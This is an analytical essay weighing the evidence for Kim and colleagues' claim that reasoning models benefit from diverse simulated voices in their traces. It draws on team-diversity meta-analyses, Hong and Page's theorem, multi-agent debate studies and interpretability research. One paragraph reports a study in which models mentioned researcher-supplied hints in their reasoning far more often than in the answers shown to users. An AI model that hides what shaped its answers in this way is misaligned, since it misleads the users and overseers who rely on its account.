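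### Training first on dialogue or monologue

In the strongest experiment, Kim and colleagues briefly fine-tuned some models before reinforcement learning, training them to reproduce example texts. One group trained on dialogues, another trained on monologues, and a baseline group had no fine-tuning.

A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote the examples. It produced 3,600 dialogues, 1,200 each with two, three and four speakers. Each dialogue opens with a description of every speaker's personality and expertise. The speakers then take turns and agree on an answer. The researchers selected 600 dialogues that reached correct answers and had the same model write correct monologues for the same problems. They used 500 examples of each kind for training and 100 of each for validation.

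All groups then had the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, with these results:

| Model | Step | After dialogues | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

The training experiment is better evidence than the mediation model because the researchers controlled what each group of models learned. Both groups saw the same problems with the same answers, so knowledge of the answers can't explain the gap in accuracy. The group trained on dialogue was also more accurate in two model families.

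Dialogue gave Qwen an early advantage but not a higher final score, since the curves later converge. Kim and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. In the main text they credit dialogue with "higher asymptotic accuracy", but in the figure caption they write that both kinds of model "eventually converge". The main text's claim fits Llama better, since they report that its monologue group levelled off at around 18%.

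Kim and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each condition. A gap of 10 points at one step could partly reflect chance, though Llama's gap of 22 points is less likely to. When they compared training algorithms on the Qwen baseline, the run with proximal policy optimization ended with a reward of 0.5665, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 52% if every answer had the right layout. They report 58% elsewhere, so results may vary by several points between runs or between ways of measuring.

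The paper is also unclear about which problems the examples contained. The methods section describes them as Countdown problems, but the three pairs of examples in the supplement are about common divisors, outfits for fashion models and people swapping balls. The comparison between the two groups is fair either way, because both worked from matching problems.

### What else differs between the examples

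The dialogues and monologues differ in more than the number of speakers. The prompt for the dialogues included an instruction to the larger model not to be too polite and a note that disagreement can help, while the prompt for the monologues included only a request for step-by-step reasoning. The dialogues were therefore more likely to contain mistakes followed by corrections.

The example about common divisors shows how the dialogues and monologues differ as training data. The problem requires pairs of numbers that multiply to 14 and share no common factor greater than 1. In the dialogue, one speaker wrongly discards the pair 2 and 7, and the other objects and restores it. The monologue includes both pairs from the start. A model trained on the dialogue is therefore trained on an example of backtracking, which the monologue lacks.

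Gandhi and colleagues had already shown that training on examples of reasoning is effective even when the examples contain no speakers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen cognitive behaviours, then applied reinforcement learning. Llama caught up with Qwen when the examples included backtracking. Wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones if they showed the same behaviours. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% accuracy when the examples had no reasoning or had meaningless filler of the same length, so extra length alone was not enough.

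The advantage of dialogue could therefore come entirely from corrections and checks. Kim and colleagues could have examined this by counting cognitive behaviours in the two sets of examples, but they report no such counts.

Fine-tuning on monologues may also have hindered the models' learning. Gandhi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on empty reasoning made Qwen stop exploring the useful behaviours. Their Llama model reached about 30% without fine-tuning, while Kim and colleagues' monologue group levelled off at 18%. Results from separate studies are not strictly comparable, and in Kim and colleagues' study the baseline models learned more slowly than the fine-tuned ones. But tidy, error-free solutions might discourage a model from searching, in which case part of the gap between the dialogue and monologue groups would reflect harm from monologue training rather than a benefit of dialogue.

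### Were the personas really different?

The dialogues build in diversity by giving every speaker a distinct description, but in the printed examples the descriptions have little effect on what the speakers contribute. In one example, a "meticulous mathematician" with a background in number theory makes a mistake about common factors, and an intuitive problem-solver who often trusts her gut catches it. In the example about outfits, a creative fashion designer explains that the order of assignment matters and calls it a permutation problem, as the mathematician might. In the example about swapped balls, a mathematician, an engineer and a creative thinker take turns narrating the next swap.

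Three examples out of 600 may not be typical. If they are, the models learned from conversations whose participants had different labels but reasoned in much the same way, so the benefit is unlikely to have come from diverse approaches.

The Llama experiment also suggests that clearly separated speakers are not essential. For that model, Kim and colleagues merged all the speakers' reasoning into a single block to keep the dialogues and monologues similar in length, which probably removed most of the markers of who was speaking. Yet Llama had the largest reported gap between dialogue and monologue. This is only a hint, because the two models differ in other ways.

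### Transfer to political misinformation

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the benefit extends to another kind of task. They fine-tuned models on Countdown dialogues, this time written by GPT-4.1, and then used reinforcement learning to train them to classify political claims. The 23,299 claims came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation whose six ratings the researchers reduced to three: true, half true and false. Early in training, the fine-tuned models improved faster than baseline models with no fine-tuning.

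The result shows that some effect of the fine-tuning carries over from arithmetic to a very different task, but without a monologue group, we can't tell whether dialogue is responsible. Five hundred worked examples from a stronger model might help a base model in many ways, such as by teaching it to reason before answering or to finish with a clear answer, and monologues from GPT-4.1 could teach both.

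### The missing comparison

The training experiment would need more groups to separate the effect of diversity from that of dialogue. The table shows the two kinds of examples the study used and two it did not.

| Examples for fine-tuning | Speakers | Personas | Prompt invites disagreement or correction | In the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue among different personas | Several | Different | Yes | Yes |
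| Plain monologue | One | None | No | Yes |
| Dialogue among identical personas | Several | Identical | Yes | No |
| Monologue with self-correction | One | None | Yes | No |

The study compares the top two rows, which differ in every respect. A dialogue among identical personas would give each speaker the same description, for example "a careful mathematician", while keeping the same problems, number of turns and frequency of corrections. Diversity would be unnecessary for the gain if models trained on these dialogues learned as fast as those trained on dialogues among different personas, while slower learning would be the first direct evidence from this kind of experiment that diversity contributes to it.

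The monologue with self-correction would also test the effect of the dialogue format. One narrator would make and repair the same errors as the speakers in the dialogues. If this worked as well as dialogue, the benefit would come from checking and backtracking, as Gandhi and colleagues' results suggest, rather than from having several speakers.

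## Diversity varied on purpose in human teams and groups of AI agents

Kim and colleagues did not vary the diversity of the voices in a trace while holding the amount of dialogue constant. The closest evidence comes from groups with separate members, either people working in teams or language models discussing a problem with one another. Diversity sometimes helps such groups, but the average benefit is small or absent. The research on human teams also gives little support to the pattern of helpful and harmful traits that Kim and colleagues take from it.

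### Personality differences in human teams

Kim and colleagues cite two papers for the view that variety in extraversion and neuroticism helps human teams and variety in conscientiousness harms them: a field study, *Relating Member Ability and Personality to Work-Team Processes and Team Effectiveness* (Barrick, Stewart and colleagues, 1998), and a review, *Cognitive Diversity in Teams* (Mello and Rentsch, 2015).

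Barrick and colleagues studied 652 employees in 51 work teams and compared the members' traits with supervisors' ratings of each team. Their main findings concern the level of each trait in a team, not how much it varied among members. Teams whose members were more conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and emotionally stable (less neurotic) received higher ratings. Mello and Rentsch's review doesn't settle the matter either. They warn that researchers define cognitive diversity in too many ways for their results to be easily compared.

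A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, is a better test. *Personality and Team Performance* (Peeters, van Tuijl and colleagues, 2006) reports correlations between the spread of each trait within a team and the team's performance, based on six samples with 332 teams in total (four samples with 222 teams for openness). The table shows these correlations beside the results for reasoning models.

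| Trait | Spread among reasoning models' voices, against their counterparts | Correlation of spread with performance in human teams | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Much higher | 0.02 | −0.13 to 0.16 |
| Agreeableness | Higher | −0.12 | −0.16 to −0.07 |
| Openness | Somewhat higher | −0.01 | −0.15 to 0.12 |
| Extraversion | Somewhat higher | 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.18 |
| Conscientiousness | Lower | −0.24 | −0.33 to −0.14 |

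The comparison between reasoning models and human teams holds only for conscientiousness. Reasoning models stand out most on neuroticism, but the spread of neuroticism in human teams has no detectable relationship with their performance. The models stand out next most on agreeableness, but human teams with a wide spread of agreeableness did slightly worse.

Even the result for conscientiousness is modest. If spread and performance follow a roughly normal joint distribution, a correlation of −0.24 means that the more uniform of two random teams would perform better about 58% of the time. Part of this correlation may also reflect teams' average conscientiousness. One careless member lowers a team's average and widens its spread, and Peeters and colleagues report a correlation of −0.22 between the two measures. The voices in the traces that Kim and colleagues print are mostly very conscientious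 as well as similar in conscientiousness, so their resemblance to good human teams may reflect little more than the benefits of careful work.

The claim about extraversion and neuroticism does have a source. Peeters and colleagues credit the positive results for both traits to a 1999 study of 82 customer-service teams by Neuman and colleagues. Judging by the sample sizes, that study supplied more than half of the 157 professional teams in their analysis. Among professional teams, the correlation between performance and spread in emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) was 0.16, with an interval that just includes zero. Among student teams, which worked on short creative or problem-solving tasks, the correlation was −0.11. Those tasks are closer to benchmark questions than customer service is.

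Many of these researchers expected a single anxious member to disrupt a team. The chemistry trace has such a member, a very neurotic voice that accounts for most of the spread. The critical verifier, the voice with the lowest possible agreeableness, raises a similar concern. A later meta-analysis, *Deep-level composition variables as predictors of team performance*, found that the agreeableness of a team's least agreeable member strongly predicted performance in field studies, though personality had only negligible effects in laboratory studies.

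A harsh critic may still be useful inside a reasoning trace, where criticism of an earlier passage doesn't hurt anyone's feelings or damage relationships. Much of the theory about human teams is about cooperation and morale, which depend on both. But this difference is a reason to doubt that human teams are a good guide to simulated voices, and it removes the support that Kim and colleagues wanted from the comparison.

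### Mixed expertise in human teams

There is much more evidence on expertise. In *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance*, Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) combined 2,638 correlations from 615 reports. They registered their methods in advance and set 0.1 as the smallest correlation they would treat as substantial.

Job-related diversity, which mostly means differences in members' functions and length of service, had an average correlation with team performance of 0.042 (95% confidence interval 0.025 to 0.058). For cognitive diversity, which in this dataset mostly means differences in education, the average was 0.020 (0.001 to 0.039). Both fall well short of the threshold. At a correlation of 0.042, the more diverse of two random teams would perform better about 51% of the time. The data on personality were too sparse to support a conclusion.

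Correlations vary widely around these averages. For job-related diversity, Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of true correlations lie between −0.15 and 0.23, so mixed expertise goes with noticeably better results in some teams and worse results in others. The correlations for both job-related and cognitive diversity were more positive on complex tasks, and diversity was also more useful in creative work and research. Hard reasoning problems arguably belong among these kinds of task. But the differences between kinds of task were small too, and nearly all the studies observed existing teams, so they can't show that diversity caused the results.

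Triana and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship Between Team Deep-Level Diversity and Team Performance*, found a similar result for diversity of personality, values and culture combined. Across 94 studies, this diversity had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01), but it was correlated with more conflict (0.14) and worse teamwork (−0.13). Kim and colleagues count conflict as one sign of productive exchange, but in these teams diversity was accompanied by more conflict and no gain in performance.

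### Hong and Page's argument

A theoretical argument for diversity has been more influential than the data. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page report that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individual performers. They argue that the best performers from a large pool of candidates tend to resemble one another, so they get stuck at the same points in a problem.

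Their theorem treats a problem as a set of possible answers, each with a value, and a solver as a rule that starts from one answer and ends at another. It assumes the following:

- A solver never moves to a worse answer, and running the same solver again from where it stopped changes nothing.
- Every solver fails to reach the best answer from at least one starting point.
- At every answer except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move on.
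- One solver has the highest average result.

Suppose a problem has four answers, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table shows where three hypothetical solvers end up from each starting point.

| Solver | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Cal | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.75 |

Ada and Ben are the two most able, but both get stuck at 3, so Ben adds nothing to what Ada can do alone. Cal is the weakest and is no help from 1 or 2, but he can get from 3 to 4, the one step Ada can't take. Ada and Cal can therefore reach 4 from any starting point by taking turns. Cal's average score doesn't show this, because his value to the team depends on where Ada fails.

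In *Making the Difference*, Page calls the benefit superadditivity, meaning that tools can achieve more together than separately. The argument is about differences in what solvers can do, so if Cal had a different temperament from Ada but also got stuck at 3, Cal would contribute nothing.

### Thompson's criticism

The theorem's comparison is less interesting than the one between Ben and Cal. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), points out that the theorem draws from a pool with unlimited copies of each solver. A group of fifty drawn at random from Ada, Ben and Cal will almost certainly include all three and so reach 4. But if 10,000 are drawn and only the best fifty are kept, all fifty will be copies of Ada, and they get stuck at 3 just as one Ada does. The "diverse" group beats this "able" group because it contains every kind of solver, including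 the best.

Thompson concludes that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions and has no bearing on hiring, since employers can't clone applicants. She also found a counterexample to the published version. If two answers have equal values, solvers can move back and forth between them forever without improving. Requiring every answer to have a different value repairs the proof.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which solvers looked for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each solver had an ordered list of three different numbers from 1 to 20. A solver with the list (3, 1, 7) looks 3 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then looks 1 place ahead, then 7, and repeats the list until three looks in a row find no higher value. There are 6,840 possible solvers. A group of ten random solvers did better than a group of the ten that were best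 individually.

Thompson reproduced this result but rejected the explanation. The theorem doesn't apply to the simulation, because every solver will probably get stuck at the second-highest value. A solver can leave that point only if the highest value lies within the next 20 places, and the chance of that is about 1%. She also tested groups chosen for the greatest possible diversity, measured by how many positions in the lists differ. They all did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

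The diversity measure in that test has its own weakness. It rates the solvers (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, but both look 1, 2 and 3 places ahead, so they get stuck at exactly the same points. The measure can therefore be at its maximum when the solvers have no complementary abilities. The expertise scores for voices have a similar problem, since two descriptions can be worded very differently even when neither voice can do anything the other can't.

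Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated Hong and Page's models and took a middle position. They accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but judge the models inadequate for showing whether and when it does. The small example still shows that a weaker solver can be worth adding if it succeeds where the others fail. Experiments are needed to find out whether real groups contain such solvers.

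### Which assumptions a model's voices could meet

The voices in a trace work one after another, as the argument requires. A model writes each passage after processing everything before it, so a later voice can start from the best answer so far.

The rule against moving to a worse answer holds only on problems where answers are easy to check. In Countdown, a model can compare each result with the target and discard the failures. An answer to a graduate chemistry question can't be checked so easily, and a confident but mistaken objection can lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

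The voices' shared knowledge limits them most where the argument requires someone who can always move on. They could still differ in which approach they try. The small Qwen model's step-120 trace lacked any multiplication, and a voice that tried it would have been to the calculating voice what Cal is to Ada. The difference that mattered there was in method, and a voice with any personality could have supplied it.

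The assumption that copies are identical fits language models worst. A model normally picks each word partly at random, so a second attempt usually differs from the first even if the voice has not changed. Fifty copies of Ada would not all stay stuck at 3. A fair test therefore compares several different voices with one voice that makes several attempts, and the same standard applies when the agents are separate models.

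### Debates between different models

Kim and colleagues suggest that designers of multi-agent systems should give the agents diverse perspectives, personalities and expertise. Researchers have tried a version of this with multi-agent debate, in which several language-model agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. The agents may be copies of one model or run on different models.

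*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) argues for using different models in a debate. Its method, Heter-MAD, picks a model at random from a pool each time an agent writes, and leaves the rest of an existing debate system unchanged. The published test covered nine benchmarks and used a pool of two models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, each equally likely to be picked.

A reanalysis of those results in *PACE* (2026) found that mixing the models always beat the average of the two single-model versions. It also beat the better of the two in three debate systems, but in a fourth, AgentVerse, the version using only GPT-4o-mini did better. The baseline without debate took one answer from each model and averaged the two accuracies, with no repeated attempts or voting, and the results table doesn't include computing costs. The gain over that baseline could therefore come from generating more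 answers.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) closes this gap by comparing debate with voting, at an equal budget, in 230 mixed teams of small models. In debate, three models discussed a question for three rounds, producing nine answers. In voting, the same models in the same proportions gave nine separate answers, and a majority vote decided the final answer. The tasks were two sets of mathematics problems and two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Debate did not beat voting, and giving more weight to the votes of the more accurate models increased voting's lead.

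Team accuracy depended mainly on how good the members were. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, teams of three mid-level models 87.0% and teams of three weak models 75.6%. Mixed teams fell between these, in the expected order. Diversity still had some value. On knowledge questions, teams of weak and mid-level models beat their best member working alone by at least 10 points in 19 combinations of team and task. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* therefore recommends pooling votes from several different small models without having them debate.

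Combining votes from different models can improve accuracy when the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is also right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right when all three are (34.3%) or exactly two are (44.1%), for a total of 78.4%. Discussion tends to make the mistakes less independent, because each agent sees the others' answers before answering again.

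Mixing models can also make a team perform worse. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams of ten agents debated for three rounds. Each mixed team had five agents from each of two models. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team did worse than a team made up only of the better of its two models. Results on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with awkward numbers, differed sharply between model pairings.

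| Models in the team | Accuracy on GSM-Hard after debate |
|---|---|
| Qwen only | 58.8% |
| Llama only | 39.3% |
| Ministral only | 20.7% |
| Qwen and Llama | 33.7% |
| Llama and Ministral | 62.0% |

The team that mixed Qwen and Llama did worse than an all-Qwen or all-Llama team, while the team that mixed the two weaker models did best of all. The task and procedure were the same, so diversity alone doesn't predict either result. Debate doesn't fully explain the Qwen and Llama team's poor result, because the team showed a similar drop when its agents revised their answers alone. *The Cost of Consensus* reports that agents in mixed teams gave in to one another about as often as agents in uniform teams, and concludes that mixing models isn't enough to counter conformity.

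The 62.0% was a real improvement over single-model debate, but the debates used more than twice as many tokens as the same agents revising alone. On GSM-Hard, the Qwen and Llama team used 16,275 tokens per question in debate and 5,407 when the agents revised alone. The Llama and Ministral team used 20,904 in debate and 9,337 alone.

*M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a broader benchmark of debate, suggests that the extreme results are unusual. Mixed teams occasionally beat the best single-model team, but most scored between the best and worst single-model teams. The paper's explanation is that different models do not necessarily reason differently. As with the number lists, agents can be nominally different without having complementary strengths.

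### Diversity of ideas and quality of answers

On open-ended tasks, people may want variety in the output. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared voting and debate among five models from different developers on two creative benchmarks, LiveIdea and MacGyver. It scored the quality of the ideas and how much they differed between sessions. It also tested Creative-MAD, a form of debate designed to keep ideas varied.

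| Method | LiveIdea quality | LiveIdea diversity | MacGyver quality | MacGyver diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 79.2 | 3.41 | 78.8 | 2.89 |
| Ordinary debate | 85.6 | 3.29 | 84.1 | 2.63 |
| Creative-MAD | 84.3 | 3.91 | 84.2 | 3.08 |

Ordinary debate improved quality by five or six points but made the ideas more alike, even though every agent ran on a different model. Creative-MAD restored the variety, but quality stayed about the same on one benchmark and fell slightly on the other. So debate can improve quality without increasing diversity, and more diversity need not improve it further. In Kim and colleagues' steering experiment, by contrast, conversation, diversity and accuracy rose together.

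### From separate agents to voices in one trace

Diversity is more likely to help a team of different models than the voices in a single model's reasoning trace. Qwen and Llama have different parameters and training, so one may have learned something the other hasn't, whereas the voices in a trace all draw on what the same model has learned. If differences between models don't reliably improve the results of debate, we can't assume that differences in tone or role among one model's voices will.

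The clearest benefit in these experiments came from pooling the votes of different models, which depends on separate answers with different errors. A trace can't easily reproduce this, because the model writes each voice with the earlier ones in its context, and an early mistake can affect all that follow. Any benefit from voices would have to come from one correcting or extending another's work, as Cal does for Ada.

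Teams made up of copies of a single model are the closer parallel, because the copies share knowledge as the voices do. The main finding of *The Cost of Consensus* is that, in such teams, agents that revise their own answers in isolation do better than agents that debate without guidance. This favours the simpler reading of Kim and colleagues' results, in which checking improves the answers and conversation is one way to check.

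None of this refutes their claim. The debating models weren't trained to work together, whereas reinforcement learning rewarded DeepSeek-R1 for whatever text led to correct answers. That training could have produced a useful division of labour among its voices that ordinary debate lacks. But because debate has failed in these ways, evidence for such a division has to come from the reasoning traces themselves, not from groups of agents.

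The mixed-model experiments vary the agents' knowledge and ability along with their point of view. A closer test would use copies of one model, giving them different personas in one group and the same persona in another, with equal numbers of agents, rounds and tokens. It would also compare both groups with a single agent that revises its own answer using the same total compute. If the group with different personas did best, the gain could not come from extra knowledge or extra text, and the case for diversity among a single model's voices would be much stronger.

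## What the voices may be, and later tests

A judge model can count the voices in a reasoning trace, but the count doesn't show what produces them. The voices might be useful turns of phrase, distinct reasoners represented inside the model, or text the model writes as it searches through possible answers. Later research mostly favours explanations that don't need distinct reasoners, although nobody appears to have directly tested the voices in DeepSeek-R1's traces.

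### Three readings

- Habits of speech: the model has learned that phrases such as "Wait" or "But what if" tend to come before useful text. The result resembles conversation because people wrote much of the text it learned from.
- Distinct reasoners: the model represents several characters internally, such as a planner and a harsh critic, and switches between them as it writes.
- Search: the model considers a hypothesis, tests it and moves on to another. Written down, any such search looks like an argument.

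| Reading | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Habits of speech | Flat wording that prompts the same checks works as well as conversational wording | Internal activity that follows a voice through all its passages, whatever words they contain |
| Distinct reasoners | Each voice has its own pattern of internal activity, and suppressing the critic's pattern removes only the critic's contributions | Patterns that don't match the voices, or random patterns that work equally well |
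| Search | A model explores and reverses itself even when it writes nothing | Dialogue beats monologue when both contain the same hypotheses and checks |

The voices could be both habits and steps in a search, since writing "Wait" could be a habit that starts a new search. Differences in character help explain good answers only if the voices are distinct reasoners. Otherwise, the diversity scores describe the style of a trace or the steps in it.

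Kim and colleagues write that their goal is "not to take sides" on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one simulated mind imagining such a discussion. They add that the distinction may be blurred, because some theorists, including George Herbert Mead and Mikhail Bakhtin, held that individual thought is itself an internalized conversation. Both options involve a simulated exchange, so they are neutral only about which kind of exchange it is. They reject the idea that the conversational structure is "merely stylistic", but they don't discuss the possibility that a trace is a search that only looks like conversation.

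Jack Clark gives a stronger version of the distinct-reasoner reading in *Import AI 444*, an issue of his AI research newsletter. He connects the study to a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, who described language models as simulators. Clark concludes that models are "becoming alive" in the limited sense that they must simulate a world to solve hard problems, and that this world can include other minds. The study doesn't establish that such simulation is necessary, because none of its experiments shows that a model without simulated minds would fail. Clark also calls DeepSeek-V3 a base model, but the study used a version trained to follow requests.

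### Does the text of a trace affect the answer?

Voices can help only if the model uses the text in which they appear. In *Position*, a 2025 paper revised for ICML 2026, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating traces as a readable record of thought, and they cite the society-of-thought study as an example. They say such analyses are often qualitative and fail to connect what a trace describes with the final result. That is a fair objection to the scores for voices, but they overlook the study's steering and training experiments, which changed how models wrote and then measured accuracy.

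Their main evidence comes from models that learned to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record (or "trace") of how the standard search algorithm A* had explored it, and the resulting path. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check every trace the models wrote. The validity of a trace was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. The researchers then trained other models on mazes paired with traces from different mazes. Accuracy was high when the traces were all correct or all swapped, but dipped when the two kinds were mixed. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the training data matters more than what the traces mean.

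Similarly, Llama and Qwen models learning to answer questions did better when trained on incorrect traces paired with correct answers than when trained on correct traces.

These experiments show that a trace can help even if it is false, but not that any text would help. In the earlier Countdown experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, wrong solutions were good training examples if they included backtracking, but meaningless filler was not. The kind of step in a trace may therefore matter even when its content is wrong. The maze models also learned by copying supplied traces, whereas reinforcement learning strengthened traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written itself and that ended in correct answers.

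Kambhampati and colleagues also dispute that "aha" marks a sudden realization. They point out that after a model writes the word, its next prediction differs only because the text is one token longer. This is a good argument against a lasting inner feeling of surprise. But the model's activity just before the word could already reflect a mismatch between two results, which would make "aha" more likely. Once written, the word influences everything that follows, so it could be useful without anyone feeling surprised, as the habit reading predicts.

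### Which steps a model uses

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step in a trace affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, cut the trace off there and asked for a final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score for a step is:

T = (|a| + |b|) / 2

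Here a is the change in the probability of the model's original answer when a step is altered but the earlier steps are intact, and b is the change when the earlier steps are altered too. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first case and from 0.40 to 0.20 in the second, then a is 0.02, b is 0.20 and T is 0.11.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if T is 0.005 or less, meaning that changing the step shifts the probability by half a percentage point or less on average. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

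Zhao and colleagues also deleted steps and asked the models to answer from what was left. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that removing half of the steps barely hurts performance, which is true of the lowest-scoring half. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead. This is evidence for both sides of the dispute, because much of what models write has little effect on their answers, but they depend on some of it.

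Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers that came before a correct check in a trace, and the model gave the wrong answer despite the check. A judge could assign such a passage to a critical voice and count it towards the trace's diversity, even though it had no effect.

Scoring the steps separately for each voice would show whether critics' passages matter more than others. The method would need some adjustment, because changing numbers tests a calculation better than it tests a remark like "Maybe there's another way."

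An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests a second test. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on traces from which they had removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps. On MATH, its average trace shrank from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The abstract describes a 66% reduction, but these figures give one third.) If a judge found fewer or more similar voices in the shorter traces, the lost diversity would have contributed nothing to accuracy on these problems.

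There is also evidence that traces contain information about what influenced an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined whether models acknowledge hints that researchers have given them. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 95.5% and 72.5%. Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that the model used it, and the paper still describes written reasoning as systematically unfaithful. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that traces are meaningless.

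### Search without words

If the search reading is right, a model should be able to change its answer without writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, observed this in HUGINN-0125, a model with 3.5 billion parameters. HUGINN passes its internal activity through the same block of layers repeatedly instead of writing out its reasoning. After each pass, researchers can decode the answer it would give at that point.

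Cui and Ye gave HUGINN 260 questions with four options each and tracked the probability of every option over 30 passes. They repeated each question with the options in 25 different orders. On a question about how starfish are classified, HUGINN first spread its probability fairly evenly across the options, then gave the most to "fish", and finally gave the most to the correct answer, "echinoderm".

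They counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes in a row, and a different option later did the same and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of the reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, and in 52% the new answer was correct. HUGINN's exploration phase lasted 54% more passes when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

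Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal. If that is a relative difference, cases without a reversal were correct about 39% of the time. Cui and Ye conclude that revising makes HUGINN more accurate, but they only compared cases with and without reversals and did not prevent or induce any. The questions that led to reversals may have differed in other ways.

If the starfish case were written out, it might read "It's a fish. Wait, a starfish isn't really a fish." By the society-of-thought study's definitions, that would be a shift and probably a conflict of perspectives, and the judge's prompt treats corrections as signs of a new voice. But HUGINN produced no dialogue, so a reversal is poor evidence of a second reasoner.

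Results from one small model can't show that DeepSeek-R1 searches in the same way, or that words add nothing when a model uses them. The faster learning after training on dialogues doesn't count against the search interpretation, because the dialogues probably contained more corrections than the monologues.

### Where self-correction comes from

A separate question is whether reinforcement learning creates new ways of reasoning or makes better use of old ones. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared nine reasoning models with the base models from which developers had made them. Their method had three steps:

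1. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into between 5 and 15 categories, each with its own function in the reasoning.
2. For each category, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of sentence.
3. They let the base model write. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, they added the vector for the category most active in the reasoning model at that point.

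They then calculated how much of the difference in accuracy this hybrid had closed:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

If a base model scored 40%, a reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid would have recovered 75% of the gap.

For four models trained only by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% on average, although the added vectors affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. The method needed only a few well-timed pushes towards steps such as checking or backtracking, and did not have to represent any characters. This fits the habit and search readings well.

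The result is much weaker for the models in the society-of-thought study. QwQ-32B's hybrid recovered about 20% of the gap. Hybrids of models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs recovered 11% on average, and those of the two smallest, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Kim and colleagues steered, recovered essentially nothing. Venhoff and colleagues did not test the full DeepSeek-R1. These models may have learned new ways of reasoning that the method couldn't reproduce, so they may still represent distinct reasoners.

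Kim and colleagues write that social reasoning emerges through reinforcement learning, not through "explicit human supervision or fine-tuning". But Venhoff and colleagues describe QwQ-32B as trained on examples of reasoning before its reinforcement learning, and Kambhampati and colleagues describe a similar stage for DeepSeek-R1, with examples curated to be readable. Both models could have picked up a conversational style from those examples. The small Qwen model supports the claim better, because it received only reinforcement learning and Kim and colleagues still report two distinct personas in its step-120 trace.

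Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the source of backtracking in the same small Llama model. They found a direction in the base model's internal activity that caused backtracking when they added it to the reasoning model, but not when they added it to the base model. Training had apparently given an existing signal a new use. They also report that properties of individual tokens can't trivially explain the effect. This is evidence against the crudest form of the habit reading, in which backtracking is only a tendency to produce words like "wait", but it doesn't show that the signal is a critic with a personality.

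### Character traits inside models

The distinct-reasoner reading has some support from research on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. To find one, researchers have a model give responses that show a trait and responses that don't, then subtract the average activity for the second set of responses from the average for the first, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Steering the model with the resulting vector can strengthen or weaken the trait. One group made ten vectors for the Big Five personality traits, one for each end of each dimension.

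Models can therefore represent the traits that the judge scored. But this supports the distinct-reasoner reading only if the traits change when the voice changes. If a passage by the critical verifier activated the vector for low agreeableness, and the vector faded when the planner resumed, the judge's scores would correspond to a change inside the model. Errors in dividing the trace among voices would make this comparison less reliable. When Kim and colleagues tested the judge on human debates, it assigned 82% of tokens to the right speaker with two speakers and 69% with four.

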